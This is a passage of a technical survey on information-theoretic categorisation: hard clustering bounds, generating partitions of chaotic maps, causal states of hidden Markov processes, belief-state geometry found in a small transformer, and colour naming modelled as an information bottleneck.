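| 3 | ±0.25 | 0.432 | 89% |
| 4 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.454 | 93% |
| No grouping | none | 0.486 | 100% |

The third category in the second row means "unsure". Both labels are equally likely there, so the category contains no information about the label, but moving the doubtful inputs into it makes the forecasts from the other two categories sharper.

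### Grouping inputs by what they predict

In both examples the forecast rises steadily with $x$, so inputs that lie close together have similar forecasts. In other cases, inputs that lie far apart can also have similar forecasts. Suppose both labels have a mean of zero, but the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 under one label and 2 under the other. A cut at zero keeps no information, because each side of zero is equally likely under both labels. A better grouping puts inputs within 0.86 of zero in one category and all others in the second, which keeps 0.286 bits. The second category has two separate parts, and it includes both $-3$ and $+3$ because both are evidence for the label with the larger standard deviation.

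As in the information bottleneck, an input's forecast $p(y|x)$ matters, not its position. With $K$ labels, a forecast is a list of $K$ probabilities that sum to one, so it is a point in a space of $K-1$ dimensions. Bhatt and colleagues describe grouping inputs as dividing up this space. They cite a result of Burshtein and colleagues that the best categories can always be convex regions in it. With two labels, these regions are intervals of one label's probability, so dynamic programming can efficiently find the best grouping by sorting the inputs by this probability and choosing where to cut the list. With no limit on the number of labels, finding the best grouping is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

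Even with two labels, sorting readings into "probably $+1$" and "probably $-1$" makes the fewest mistakes but may keep much less information than another grouping. Bhatt and colleagues give an example in which an instrument reveals the label with probability 0.1 and otherwise displays a question mark, so it supplies 0.1 bits on average. If we divide the question marks at random between the two labels, the categories keep 0.007 bits. If we put all the question marks with $+1$, so that the other category contains only cases where the label is certainly $-1$, they keep 0.052 bits. Guessing from either pair of categories is wrong 45% of the time.

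The result hardly changes when the question marks are not divided at random. Bhatt and colleagues checked this by letting each uninformative reading favour one label very slightly, so that the "most probable label" rule involves no chance. The difference arises because the second grouping keeps one kind of strong evidence separate from the uninformative readings, while the first mixes them into both kinds.

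This failure occurs only when the measurement contains little information. If the measurement contains $I \ge 0.6$ bits about a two-valued label, grouping its values by their most probable label keeps at least $1-h\big((1-I)/2\big)$ bits. For example, if the measurement contains 0.9 bits, grouping keeps at least 0.71 bits.

### Why hard categories can be optimal

A doubtful input could go to either category with some probability, and this may seem better than forcing a choice. It doesn't help if the number of categories is fixed and the only aim is to keep information about $Y$. A soft rule amounts to drawing a random number $U$ and then applying a hard rule that depends on $U$. Since $U$ has nothing to do with $Y$,

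$$I(T;Y) \le I(T,U;Y) = I(T;Y|U).$$

The last expression is the average information over all the hard rules that the random number might select. At least one of these rules must give at least the average information, so using that rule every time does no worse.

Geiger and Amjad (2016), in *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information*, reached the same conclusion geometrically. The possible soft assignments form a polytope, a flat-sided solid, and the hard assignments are its corners. For a given joint distribution of inputs and labels, $I(T;Y)$ is a convex function of the assignment, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. The same proof covers the deterministic information bottleneck, because its penalty on the entropy of the categories preserves convexity. The ordinary information bottleneck favors random assignments, so its solutions are generally soft. Whether categories should be hard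 or soft therefore depends on which penalties apply to the system.

Geiger and Amjad also show that hard assignments remain optimal when the target is grouped too, if each side has its own rule. For example, one rule might sort words and another the books that contain them. But the result fails if both sides must share a rule. In their example, two related variables each take three values, and a single rule must sort both into two categories. The best hard rule keeps 0.0288 bits of mutual information between the two category labels, while a rule that sends the middle value to the first category 65% of the time keeps 0.0316 bits. A shared rule is needed when a system groups the states of a process so that the current group predicts the next one, because both groups come from the same codebook.

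### How many categories are enough

The Gaussian example needed only four categories to keep 93% of the information. Bhatt and colleagues asked what is possible in the worst case. For a label with two values and a measurement with $I$ bits about it, they proved that at most

$$\frac{52}{1-\eta}\,\max\{\log_2(1/I),\,1\}$$

categories are enough to keep a fraction $\eta$ of the information. The number of possible measurements does not appear in the formula, and the measurements can even be continuous.

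The proof gives each input a score, the divergence between its forecast $p(y|x)$ and the overall distribution $p(y)$. The average score is $I$. Inputs with scores far below $I$ contribute little to it, so they can share one category. The rest go into bands, each a fixed factor higher than the one below, with separate bands for inputs that favour each label. Inputs in the same band have nearly the same score and favour the same label, so merging them loses little information. The number of bands needed to cover the range from $I$ to the highest possible score grows with the logarithm of their ratio, which is where $\log(1/I)$ comes from.

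Some sources really do require this many categories. Bhatt and colleagues constructed one in which strong evidence is rare and weak evidence is common, in such a proportion that every level of strength contributes about the same amount of information. One category can capture only a narrow range of strengths. For this source, $M$ categories keep at most a fraction

$$\frac{2M}{\ln(1.96/I)}$$

of the information. Two categories therefore keep a vanishing share as $I$ goes to zero, quite unlike the Gaussian case with its floor of 64%.

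These bounds determine how the number of categories grows, but they give only a rough idea of the number itself. When the measurement contains a millionth of a bit, the first formula guarantees 90% with 10,364 categories, while the second shows only that at least seven are needed. The constant 52 is an artefact of the proof, not an estimate of how many categories a practical system needs. For measurements that are already informative, a bound on the loss in bits is more useful. Earlier work cited by Bhatt and colleagues showed that for two labels the loss is at most a constant divided by $M^2$, so doubling the number of categories divides the bound by four. In the Gaussian example, going from two categories to four reduced the loss from 0.117 to 0.032 bits, which is close to that rate.

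With $K$ labels, where $K$ is more than two, the sufficient number is

$$\left[\frac{52}{1-\sqrt{\eta}}\,\log_2\frac{K-1}{(1-\sqrt{\eta})\,I}\right]^{K-1}.$$

The exponent appears because the construction turns the label into a series of yes-or-no questions ("is it the first label?", "if not, is it the second?") and builds a separate set of categories for each question. An input's final category combines its categories from all the questions, so the numbers of categories multiply. Keeping a smaller share of the information takes fewer questions, and for any share $\eta$ below $k/(K-1)$, the number of categories grows only as the $k$-th power of $\log(1/I)$. With five labels, for example, keeping any fixed share below a quarter needs a number of categories proportional to $\log(1/I)$, while the number guaranteed to keep nearly everything grows as the fourth power of $\log(1/I)$.

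It is less clear when that many categories are necessary. For every $K$, some sources need a number of categories at least proportional to $\log(1/I)$, which settles the growth rate for shares below $1/(K-1)$. For shares close to 1, Bhatt and colleagues conjecture that the exponent $K-1$ is unavoidable. They proved that no guarantee can hold for all $K$ at once, because for any fixed number of categories, there are sources with so many labels that even the best grouping keeps an arbitrarily small share.

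### A chaotic sequence recorded as left or right

So far each measurement stood alone. In a sequence, later symbols can supply what the first one lost. The standard example is the tent map, which moves a point in the interval from 0 to 1 according to

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases}2x_t, & x_t\le \tfrac12\\ 2(1-x_t), & x_t>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The map stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it back onto itself. *Causation Entropy from Symbolic Representations of Dynamical Systems* (Cafaro, Lord and colleagues, 2015) notes that a typical trajectory spreads evenly over the interval in the long run. The data are therefore uniform, with no clusters. Suppose an observer records only whether each point is left (0) or right (1) of $\tfrac12$.

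A trajectory that starts at $x_0=0.3$ continues to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so its record is 0110. We can recover the start by working backwards from the last symbol, which means that $x_3$ lies between 0 and 0.5. A point to the right of $\tfrac12$ equals $1-x'/2$, where $x'$ is its successor, so $x_2$ lies between 0.75 and 1, and $x_1$ between 0.5 and 0.625. A point to the left equals $x'/2$, so $x_0$ lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each step backwards halves the interval. Twenty symbols locate the starting point to within a millionth, and the full infinite sequence of one-bit measurements determines it exactly, and with it the whole trajectory.

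A partition with this property is called a generating partition. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (Rupe, Vesselinov and Crutchfield, 2022) defines it by a one-to-one match between starting points and infinite symbol sequences, with exceptions of total probability zero. The paper explains that the starting point can be recovered because of chaos, since trajectories that spread apart exponentially going forward converge exponentially going backward. Without this spreading, later symbols may add no information about the starting point. Under the map $x\to 1-x$, for instance, every point alternates between left and right forever, so the first symbol determines all the others.

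The cut has to be at $\tfrac12$ because the fold is there. Two points at equal distances on either side of the fold have the same successor, so all their later symbols are identical and only the current symbol can distinguish them. If the peak of the tent moves to 0.3, so that the map rises as $x/0.3$ and falls as $(1-x)/0.7$, the points still spread evenly over the interval, but the generating cut moves to 0.3. An algorithm that used only the distribution of points therefore could not find the cut.

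How much prediction survives depends on what the observer wants to predict. With the cut at $\tfrac12$, the symbols behave like tosses of a fair coin, so the past symbols contain no information about the next one. The exact position would determine the next symbol, providing 1 bit of information. Each step gives the observer one more bit about the starting point, but the stretching also doubles the uncertainty about the present position, and the two effects cancel. After twenty symbols, the observer knows almost exactly where the trajectory began but can only guess which side of the cut it will be on next.

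A different pair of categories, the middle half and the two outer quarters taken together, predicts the next side perfectly. This works because the next point is to the right of $\tfrac12$ exactly when the current one lies between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$. But this partition is not generating, since a point $x$ and its mirror image $1-x$ always have the same symbols. Two categories can preserve the trajectory or perfectly predict the next side, but not both.

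### When the cut is in the wrong place

In practice, experimenters don't know where the fold is and often pick a convenient threshold, such as the middle of the observed range. Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, studied what happens when the tent map is cut at $\tfrac12+d$ instead of $\tfrac12$. Points within $|d|$ of the fold then receive the same symbol as their mirror images, so the record no longer distinguishes them.

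Bollt and colleagues measured the effect by the topological entropy, the rate at which the number $N_n$ of different words of length $n$ grows:

$$h_T = \limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{\ln N_n}{n}.$$

At $d=0$ all $2^n$ words occur and the entropy is $\ln 2$. At $d=\pm\tfrac12$ every point gets the same symbol and the entropy is zero. In between, the entropy both rises and falls as the cut moves away from $\tfrac12$, even though a larger displacement makes more pairs of points indistinguishable. The curve resembles a devil's staircase, with many flat stretches at different heights. It was computed for 1,024 positions of the cut from a trajectory of about a million points, and then almost exactly by another method.

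Entropy can rise because words that disappear can come back. The symbol $a$ marks points left of the displaced cut, and $b$ marks points right of it. With the cut at 0.375, the trajectory 0.36, 0.72, 0.56, 0.88, 0.24 produces the word $abbba$. Moving the cut to 0.3125 changes the first symbol to $b$, and no other trajectory produces $abbba$. When the cut moves further, to 0.25, a different trajectory, 0.13, 0.26, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08, produces the word again. Bollt and colleagues found similar irregular curves for the Hénon map, a standard two-dimensional chaotic system, and for measurements of the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture whose composition oscillates.

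They call the result of a misplaced cut a "severe misrepresentation" of the system. That is fair if the goal is to infer the system's entropy or its set of possible words, but a small displacement does less damage to the information in the record. With the cut at 0.47, the trajectory falls into the ambiguous zone between 0.47 and 0.53 in only 6% of steps, and the two candidate points there are never more than 0.06 apart.

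A displaced cut also makes the symbols look as if they had a memory. With the cut at 0.47, a point on the right is followed by another on the right 55.7% of the time, while a point on the left is followed by either side equally often. Cafaro and colleagues estimated how many past symbols contain information about the next one. The answer was none for a cut at 0.5, but three at 0.444, four at 0.47 and five at 0.516. Adding a second cut did not reliably simplify matters, since the number could go up or down depending on where the new cut was. The map itself has the same one-step rule throughout, so these differences come entirely from the way the observer records it. (The unrecorded position then acts as a hidden state behind the symbols.)

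### Why high entropy does not guarantee a good partition

Theory seems to offer a way to find the right partition. A partition's entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given all the earlier ones, and the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy of a system is the highest entropy rate that any partition can produce. Rupe and colleagues note that generating partitions attain this maximum, so one could try many partitions and choose the one whose symbols have the highest entropy rate.

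Kennel and Buhl (2002), in *Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data*, show that choosing the partition with the highest estimated entropy can go wrong. Suppose we divide the space into very small boxes and give each box a symbol at random. In a finite record, every point will probably fall into a box that no earlier point has visited, so each symbol is in effect drawn at random. The estimated entropy is then as high as the number of symbols allows, and we end up choosing a useless partition. Its true entropy rate cannot exceed the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy, but a finite record is too short to reveal the repetitions. Kennel and Buhl add that measurement noise makes larger sets of symbols look better than they are, and that the true entropy is usually unknown, so we can't check the estimate against it.

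The tent map with its peak at 0.3 is a milder example. Its generating cut, at 0.3, produces independent symbols with an entropy of 0.881 bits each, which equals the map's Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy. A cut at 0.5 makes the two symbols equally common, so an estimate based only on their frequencies gives 1 bit per symbol. The wrong cut looks better because this estimate ignores what earlier symbols reveal about later ones.

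The random boxes fail for a different reason. Each symbol supplies one bit about the position by excluding half of the boxes, but the remaining boxes are scattered over the whole space. Entropy is the same whether the remaining possibilities are neighbours or far apart. Distance could be ignored when the aim was to predict a label, but a criterion for recovering an approximate position has to include it.

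Kennel and Buhl's criterion is that a short run of symbols should confine the point to a small region. Their method, symbolic false nearest neighbours, tests this as follows:

1. Turn the symbols around each moment into two numbers between 0 and 1. The digits of the first are the current and past symbols, and the digits of the second are the future symbols, with those nearest in time counting most.
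2. For each moment, find the other moment whose pair of numbers is closest.
3. Measure how far apart the original points are at those two moments, and rank this distance against the distances between randomly chosen pairs of points.
4. Count the share of neighbours whose rank exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.01 and 0.3. These are the false neighbours, which are close in symbols but far apart in space.

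A search algorithm then adjusts the partition's boundaries to minimize this share. The random boxes do badly on this test because their symbolic neighbours can be anywhere.

Kennel and Buhl tried the method on 2,000 points from the Ikeda map, a two-dimensional chaotic system. The best of six runs came very close to a partition that another method had computed from the system's equations. As the share of false neighbours fell during the search, the error in the topological entropy also fell, although not at every step. The method still found a boundary close to a correct one when 10% noise was added to data from the Lozi map, whose generating partitions are known. For measurements of bubbles and of heat release in an engine, no correct partition is available, but the method left far fewer large errors than a partition that made all symbols equally common.

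With a threshold of 0.3, the method would miss the ambiguity from the tent-map cut at 0.47, because points 0.06 apart rank at only 0.12 among random pairs. A threshold of 0.01 could detect it, but real noise might also produce errors of that size. Kennel and Buhl also warn that a system can have many generating partitions, so different runs may return different but equally good partitions. They call generating partitions "irrelevant entirely" for predicting one measured variable from another. For that task, the same test can use distances in the second variable, which changes the best categories.

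A one-dimensional map can be partitioned at its folds. In higher dimensions the boundary can be complicated. Researchers conjecture that for the Hénon map it is a zigzag curve, which no single threshold can match. In *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns*, Li and Lan (2026) define a generating partition as one that strictly matches trajectories with permitted symbol sequences. They write that mathematicians have proved such partitions exist only for hyperbolic systems, in which every direction stretches or contracts at a definite rate, and they regard existence in other systems as an open problem. Their method also searches for partitions in continuous-time systems, such as the Lorenz equations. It first reduces the motion to a series of crossings through a surface and then partitions the map from each crossing to the next.

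## Hidden Markov processes: when finitely many states suffice for prediction

Remembering every past symbol is always enough to predict a string as well as possible, but the memory required grows without limit. For some sources, a predictor can do equally well by grouping the possible pasts into a few categories and remembering only which category the current past belongs to. Other sources require infinitely many categories.

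Both kinds occur among hidden Markov processes. Such a process has a set of hidden states, which is finite in all the examples below. At each step it emits a symbol and either moves to another state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. The observer sees the symbols but not the states.

### Causal states

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two pasts in the same category when they give the same probabilities for every possible future, of every length:

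$$\overleftarrow{x}\sim\overleftarrow{x}'\quad\text{when}\quad P(\overrightarrow{X}\,|\,\overleftarrow{x}) = P(\overrightarrow{X}\,|\,\overleftarrow{x}').$$

The arrows mark the past and the future. These categories are the causal states of the process. They are sufficient categories with the past as the input and the future as the target, so the state alone is enough to predict the future as well as the whole past would allow. "Causal" here means only that one kind of event tends to follow another, and the definition involves no interventions.

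Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that any other set of states that predicts equally well must refine the causal states, except on pasts with total probability zero. A state that mixed pasts from two causal states would average their different forecasts and so lose information about the future.

Since each state of an equally good rival lies inside a single causal state, the rival's states have at least as much entropy as the causal states. The entropy of the causal states, $C_\mu = H(S)$, is therefore the smallest average memory, in bits, that permits the best possible prediction. A rival with exactly this entropy must be the same partition with its states relabeled.

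The current causal state and the next symbol also determine the next state, so an observer can forget everything else. This is because if two pasts give the same forecast and the same symbol follows both, the two longer pasts also give the same forecast. Categories chosen to predict only the next symbol may lack this property. In the repeating sequence 00110011..., the two categories "0 comes next" and "1 comes next" predict the next symbol perfectly. But when a 0 arrives, an observer who remembers only the category cannot tell whether it is the first or second 0 of its pair, and so cannot predict the symbol after it. The process has four causal states, one for each position in the cycle.

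The theorems do not limit the number of causal states, which can be finite or infinite.

### Two processes with two causal states

Consider a source that never emits two 0s in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0 it is always 1. Only the last symbol matters, so there are two causal states. If a share $p$ of the symbols are 0s, then $p = \tfrac12(1-p)$, because every 0 follows a 1 and half of the 1s precede a 0. This gives $p = \tfrac13$, and the memory needed is

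$$C_\mu = -\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13 - \tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23 = 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

The next symbol has an entropy of 1 bit after a 1 and 0 bits after a 0, so the entropy rate is $\tfrac23\cdot 1 + \tfrac13\cdot 0 = \tfrac23$ bit per symbol.

The past contains less than these 0.918 bits of information about the future. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) gives the mutual information between past and future as 0.2516 bits, which is the difference between 0.918, the uncertainty about a symbol without knowledge of the past, and the entropy rate of 0.667. An observer must therefore store 0.918 bits to gain 0.252 bits about the future. The observer cannot store less because the two states give different forecasts, but the future only partly reveals the state. If the next symbol is 0, the last one must have been 1, but if the next symbol is 1, the last one was equally likely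 to be either.

A second source, the Even Process, emits 1s only in blocks of even length between 0s. After a 0 or a completed pair of 1s, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After the first 1 of a pair, the next symbol is always 1. Like the first source, this one spends two thirds of its time in one state and one third in the other, so $C_\mu$ is again 0.918 bits and the entropy rate is $\tfrac23$ bit.

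An observer needs very different amounts of past data to identify the state of each source. For the first, the last symbol is enough. For the Even Process, the observer has to know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. A run of 1s can be arbitrarily long, so no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough, even though the observer only has to distinguish two categories of pasts.

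### What merges first when memory is limited

In these examples, we could read the causal states off the description of the source. Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, derive them from a trade-off between memory and prediction. They choose a soft assignment of pasts to states $R$ so as to minimise

$$I(\overleftarrow{X};R) + \beta\, I(\overleftarrow{X};\overrightarrow{X}\,|\,R).$$

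The first term is the memory, and the second is the information about the future that the states lose. This is the information bottleneck with the future as its target, so a past again belongs to a state to the degree that their forecasts agree. As $\beta$ grows, prediction gets more weight, and each past goes to the single state with the closest forecast. With enough states, every past can have a state whose forecast matches its own exactly, and the result is the causal states.

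The penalty on memory has to approach zero without reaching it because, as Still and colleagues point out, without a penalty the causal states do no better than any finer partition that predicts equally well.

When $\beta$ is finite, the states with the most similar forecasts merge first. Still and Crutchfield demonstrate this on a source with two hidden states, $A$ and $B$. From $A$, the source always emits 1, then stays or moves to $B$ with equal probability. From $B$, it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to $A$, again with equal probability. Each 0 therefore reveals that the source is in $A$. After $n$ further 1s, the source is in $B$ with probability $n/(n+1)$, so the next symbol is 0 with probability

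$$\frac{n}{2(n+1)} = 0,\ 0.25,\ 0.33,\ 0.38,\ 0.40,\ \dots$$

The probability approaches 0.5 but differs for every count, so this source has infinitely many causal states, most of them nearly alike. The table uses pasts of five symbols and futures of two. A five-symbol past can only distinguish counts of zero, one, two, three, four, and five or more, so prediction without loss requires six states.

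| States | Bits kept about the past | Predictive information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

In the three-state model, the counts with the two most distinctive forecasts, zero and one, each have their own state, and the third state covers all higher counts. A direct calculation with the probabilities above shows that separating zero from all higher counts takes 0.81 bits and loses 9% of the information. Giving a count of one its own state as well reduces the loss to about 2%. Distinguishing zero from one therefore matters much more for prediction than distinguishing four from five, and two or three states keep most of the information that infinitely many would.

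Other sources don't compress this well. In the sequence 00110011..., each of the four causal states predicts a different pair of next symbols (00, 01, 11 or 10) with certainty. Reducing the memory from 2 bits to 1 therefore also halves the predictive information.

The choice of window can distort such results. With pasts of three symbols, Still and colleagues found three states for the Even Process, because the past 111 does not reveal whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The extra state raised the estimated memory from 0.918 to 1.48 bits. The windows also contained only 0.292 of the 0.918 bits of predictive information that Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) report in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*. With equal windows for past and future, covering 90% requires at least eight symbols in each. Marzen and Crutchfield proved that compressing the causal states gives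 the same result as compressing the infinite pasts, which avoids the problem for a source whose causal states are already known.

When a source was known only from data, Still and colleagues corrected for sampling error with the method from *How many clusters?*. Using 100 symbols from the source without double 0s, they selected two states and estimated their entropy at 0.938 bits, close to the true value of 0.918.

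### Infinitely many states from three hidden causes

The source that required the observer to count 1s has only two hidden states, so its infinitely many causal states come from the observer's uncertainty. To follow that uncertainty, let $\eta$ be the observer's belief state, a row vector with a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to $j$. When the observer sees $x$, the belief state becomes

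$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, note that the belief states that keep occurring in the long run correspond exactly to the causal states, provided the description of the source has as few hidden states as possible.

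The three-state process Mess3 has far more belief states than the counting example. In the version that Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and changes to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its own token, A, B or C, with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. An observer who starts with equal probabilities for the three states arrives at these beliefs:

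| Tokens seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| BA | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. A token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle that reaches close to that token's corner. Each later token shrinks and distorts the result again, so the possible beliefs form a fractal, a set with structure at every scale. This set is uncountably infinite, and no finite set of causal states is enough to predict Mess3.

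The process has discrete hidden states and discrete tokens, but the internal states of an optimal predictor are not discrete, because the same token can come from different hidden states. If each hidden state always emitted its own token, the predictor would be certain of the hidden state after every token, and three causal states would be enough. We therefore can't conclude from a good predictor's continuous internal states that the source lacks discrete states, or expect the predictor to form discrete categories just because the source is discrete.

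### Belief states in a transformer

Shai and colleagues tested whether a neural network trained on such a source would form this geometry. They used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the input, and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Their network was tiny, with four layers, vectors of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens. They trained it only to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences and never gave it the hidden states or the beliefs.

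After training, they recorded the final residual stream for every possible input at every position and computed the correct belief state for each input. They then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that made $Wa + c$ as close as possible to the belief state, where $a$ is the vector of activations. In the resulting two-dimensional view of the 64-dimensional activations, the points closely reproduced the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004 in coordinates that run from 0 to 1.

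A regression on 64 numbers is flexible enough that it might have imposed the shape on the data. To test this, Shai and colleagues reassigned the belief states to the inputs at random, which preserves the fractal but breaks its connection to the tokens. The regression then placed every input near the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and found about the same error on the other 80%. The geometry emerged gradually during training, and the regression's error fell as next-token prediction improved.

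These controls show that the geometry is present in the activations, but not that the network represents more than its next prediction. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A is $0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_A$, where $\eta_A$ is the believed probability of state A, and the same formula holds for B and C. The three next-token probabilities therefore determine the belief state exactly. Since the final layer has to contain the information for the next prediction, in this process it must also contain the information about the belief state.

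In a second process, belief states are easier to tell apart from next-token probabilities. The process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer who begins at an unknown point has to work out where each group of three starts. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit but differ about later ones. No single layer, including the final one, contained the belief geometry, but Shai and colleagues recovered it by regression when they joined the activations from all the layers into one vector. Distances between the projected activations matched distances between belief states well ($R^2 = 0.95$) but distances between next-token probabilities poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$).

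This is better evidence that the network keeps information about the more distant future, although the longer vector also gives the regression more freedom to fit. Shai and colleagues explain the result by noting that a distinction that makes no difference to the next token may matter a few tokens later. A recurrent network's only memory of the past is the state it carries from step to step, so the theorems on causal states imply that it needs these distinctions for optimal next-token prediction. A transformer has access to the earlier tokens at each position, so it is much less clear that it needs them, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that recurrent networks trained on the same two processes represent the belief geometry.

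The linear form of the representation is an empirical finding, and accurate prediction does not require it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. They did not test whether their networks use the geometry to update beliefs. Their sources had at most five hidden states. For text or a board game, the space of beliefs would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could represent it only in compressed form.

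### The price of discrete features

A system with finitely many internal categories can still approximate an infinite set of belief states. Marzen and Crutchfield derived upper bounds on how many categories it needs. They divide the space of beliefs into small cubes with sides of length $\epsilon$ and treat all the beliefs in a cube as one feature. Empty cubes don't count, so the number of features depends on how the beliefs fill the space. For small $\epsilon$, the number of occupied cubes grows as

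$$N \sim \left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{D_0},$$

where $D_0$ is the box-counting dimension. This is 1 for a line and 2 for a filled triangle, and can lie anywhere in between for a fractal. Nearby beliefs give similar forecasts, and Marzen and Crutchfield argue that the predictive information lost, $d$, shrinks at least roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$. The number of features needed therefore grows no faster than

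$$N \lesssim \left(\frac{1}{d}\right)^{D_0}.$$

For a version of Mess3 with noisier tokens, which match the hidden state only 60% of the time, their estimate of $D_0$ is about 1.9. The bound then allows for 79 times as many features each time the permitted loss falls by a factor of ten. Another of their sources also has three hidden states, but its $D_0$ is about 0.3, so the bound allows for only twice as many features for the same reduction in loss. The growth in the number of features therefore depends on the dimension of the belief set and can differ between sources with the same number of hidden states.

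The memory needed to store a feature grows much more slowly than the number of features. It is at most about $D_1\log_2(1/d)$ bits, where the information dimension $D_1$ accounts for how often the source visits each part of the set. Since $D_1$ is never larger than $D_0$, a tenfold reduction in loss adds at most about 6.3 bits for the noisier Mess3, but no finite memory is enough for zero loss.

For Mess3 the exponent in the bound on $N$ can be cut in half. The future depends on the past only through the hidden state, so by the data-processing inequality, the divergence between two forecasts is at most the divergence between the beliefs behind them. If $\bar\eta$ is the average belief in a cube, then

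$$D[\eta\,\|\,\bar\eta] \le \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_i \frac{(\eta_i-\bar\eta_i)^2}{\bar\eta_i}.$$

Each difference in the numerator is at most $\epsilon$, and in Mess3 the believed probabilities stay above a fixed positive number. The loss therefore falls at least as fast as $\epsilon^2$, and $N$ grows no faster than $(1/d)^{D_0/2}$. With $D_0 = 1.9$, reducing the loss tenfold takes about 9 times as many features, rather than 79 times as many. This agrees with the earlier result for a two-valued label, where the forecasts lie on a line and doubling the number of categories divides the bound on the loss by four.

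A simpler way to get discrete features is to remember the last $L$ symbols. As $L$ grows, the number of possible strings rises exponentially and the loss falls exponentially. If the loss falls at a slow rate, this takes many more features than dividing up the beliefs. Marzen and Crutchfield note that the number of features needed can grow without bound even for a source with finitely many causal states. The Even Process is an example, since two states are enough to predict it perfectly but no fixed number of past symbols is.

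The amount of data limits how many states a learner can justify. With $T$ observations, estimates of the loss fluctuate by roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, so adding states that reduce the loss by less than this would only fit noise. For the source that required counting 1s, the loss falls exponentially with the number of states, so Marzen and Crutchfield expected the number of justified states to grow only as $\log T$. They confirmed this by fitting models to simulated data.

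## Colour names: categories without clusters

Colours, like the belief states of a hidden Markov process, shade into one another, yet people sort them into a few named categories. Linguists study these names with a standard set of 330 colour chips. Of these, 320 form a grid of 40 equally spaced hues and eight equally spaced levels of lightness, with every chip as saturated as its hue and lightness allow. The other ten range from white through grey to black. The grid has no gaps, so the spacing of the chips doesn't indicate where green should end and blue begin.

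The World Color Survey used this grid to collect colour names from native speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies. Some of these languages cover the whole grid with three major terms, while English has eleven. The boundaries differ, but unrelated languages have similar systems. In 1969 Berlin and Kay proposed that languages add terms in a fixed order, starting with dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue, then the rest. We therefore have to explain both the variety and the regularity of colour names without relying on gaps between the chips.

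### A speaker, a word and a listener

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, treat naming as compression. A speaker sees a chip $c$ but perceives it imprecisely, so the percept is a probability distribution over colours $u$:

$$m_c(u) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u-c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The distances are in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. The blur $\sigma$ is 8 units, a distance at which people can easily tell two colours apart.

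The speaker then chooses a word $w$ with probability $q(w|m)$. The listener knows the speaker's habits and averages all the percepts that could have led to that word:

$$\hat m_w(u) = \sum_m q(m|w)\,m(u).$$

A listener who hears "blue" therefore ends up with a broad distribution over the colours that this speaker calls blue. The average divergence between percept and reconstruction is $I(M;U) - I(W;U)$, so the most accurate vocabulary is the one with the largest $I(W;U)$. The complexity of a vocabulary is $I(M;W)$, the number of bits its words carry about the percept. An efficient language minimises

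$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U).$$

This is the information bottleneck, with the percept as the input, the word as the category and the colour as the target. The blur serves the same purpose as the small clouds that Strouse and Schwab put around their points. They had to choose the width of the clouds freely, but measurements of human colour vision suggest a width for the blur.

Perceived colour changes smoothly from chip to chip, so a small vocabulary always loses some information. As $\beta$ increases, the best vocabulary grows from a single word to a separate word for each of the 330 chips.

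### How close languages come to the limit

Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated $q(w|m)$ for the survey languages and for English from the share of speakers who gave each name to a chip. They left 15 languages out of the quantitative comparison because some chips had fewer than five usable responses. For each remaining language, they looked for the value of $\beta$ at which it came closest to the optimum.

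The average shortfall was 0.18 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.07. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, a short workshop paper by Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), reports the same figure when comparing each language with an optimal system of equal complexity. In that comparison, the figure means that a typical language's words convey 0.18 bits less about the colour than the best possible words of the same complexity.

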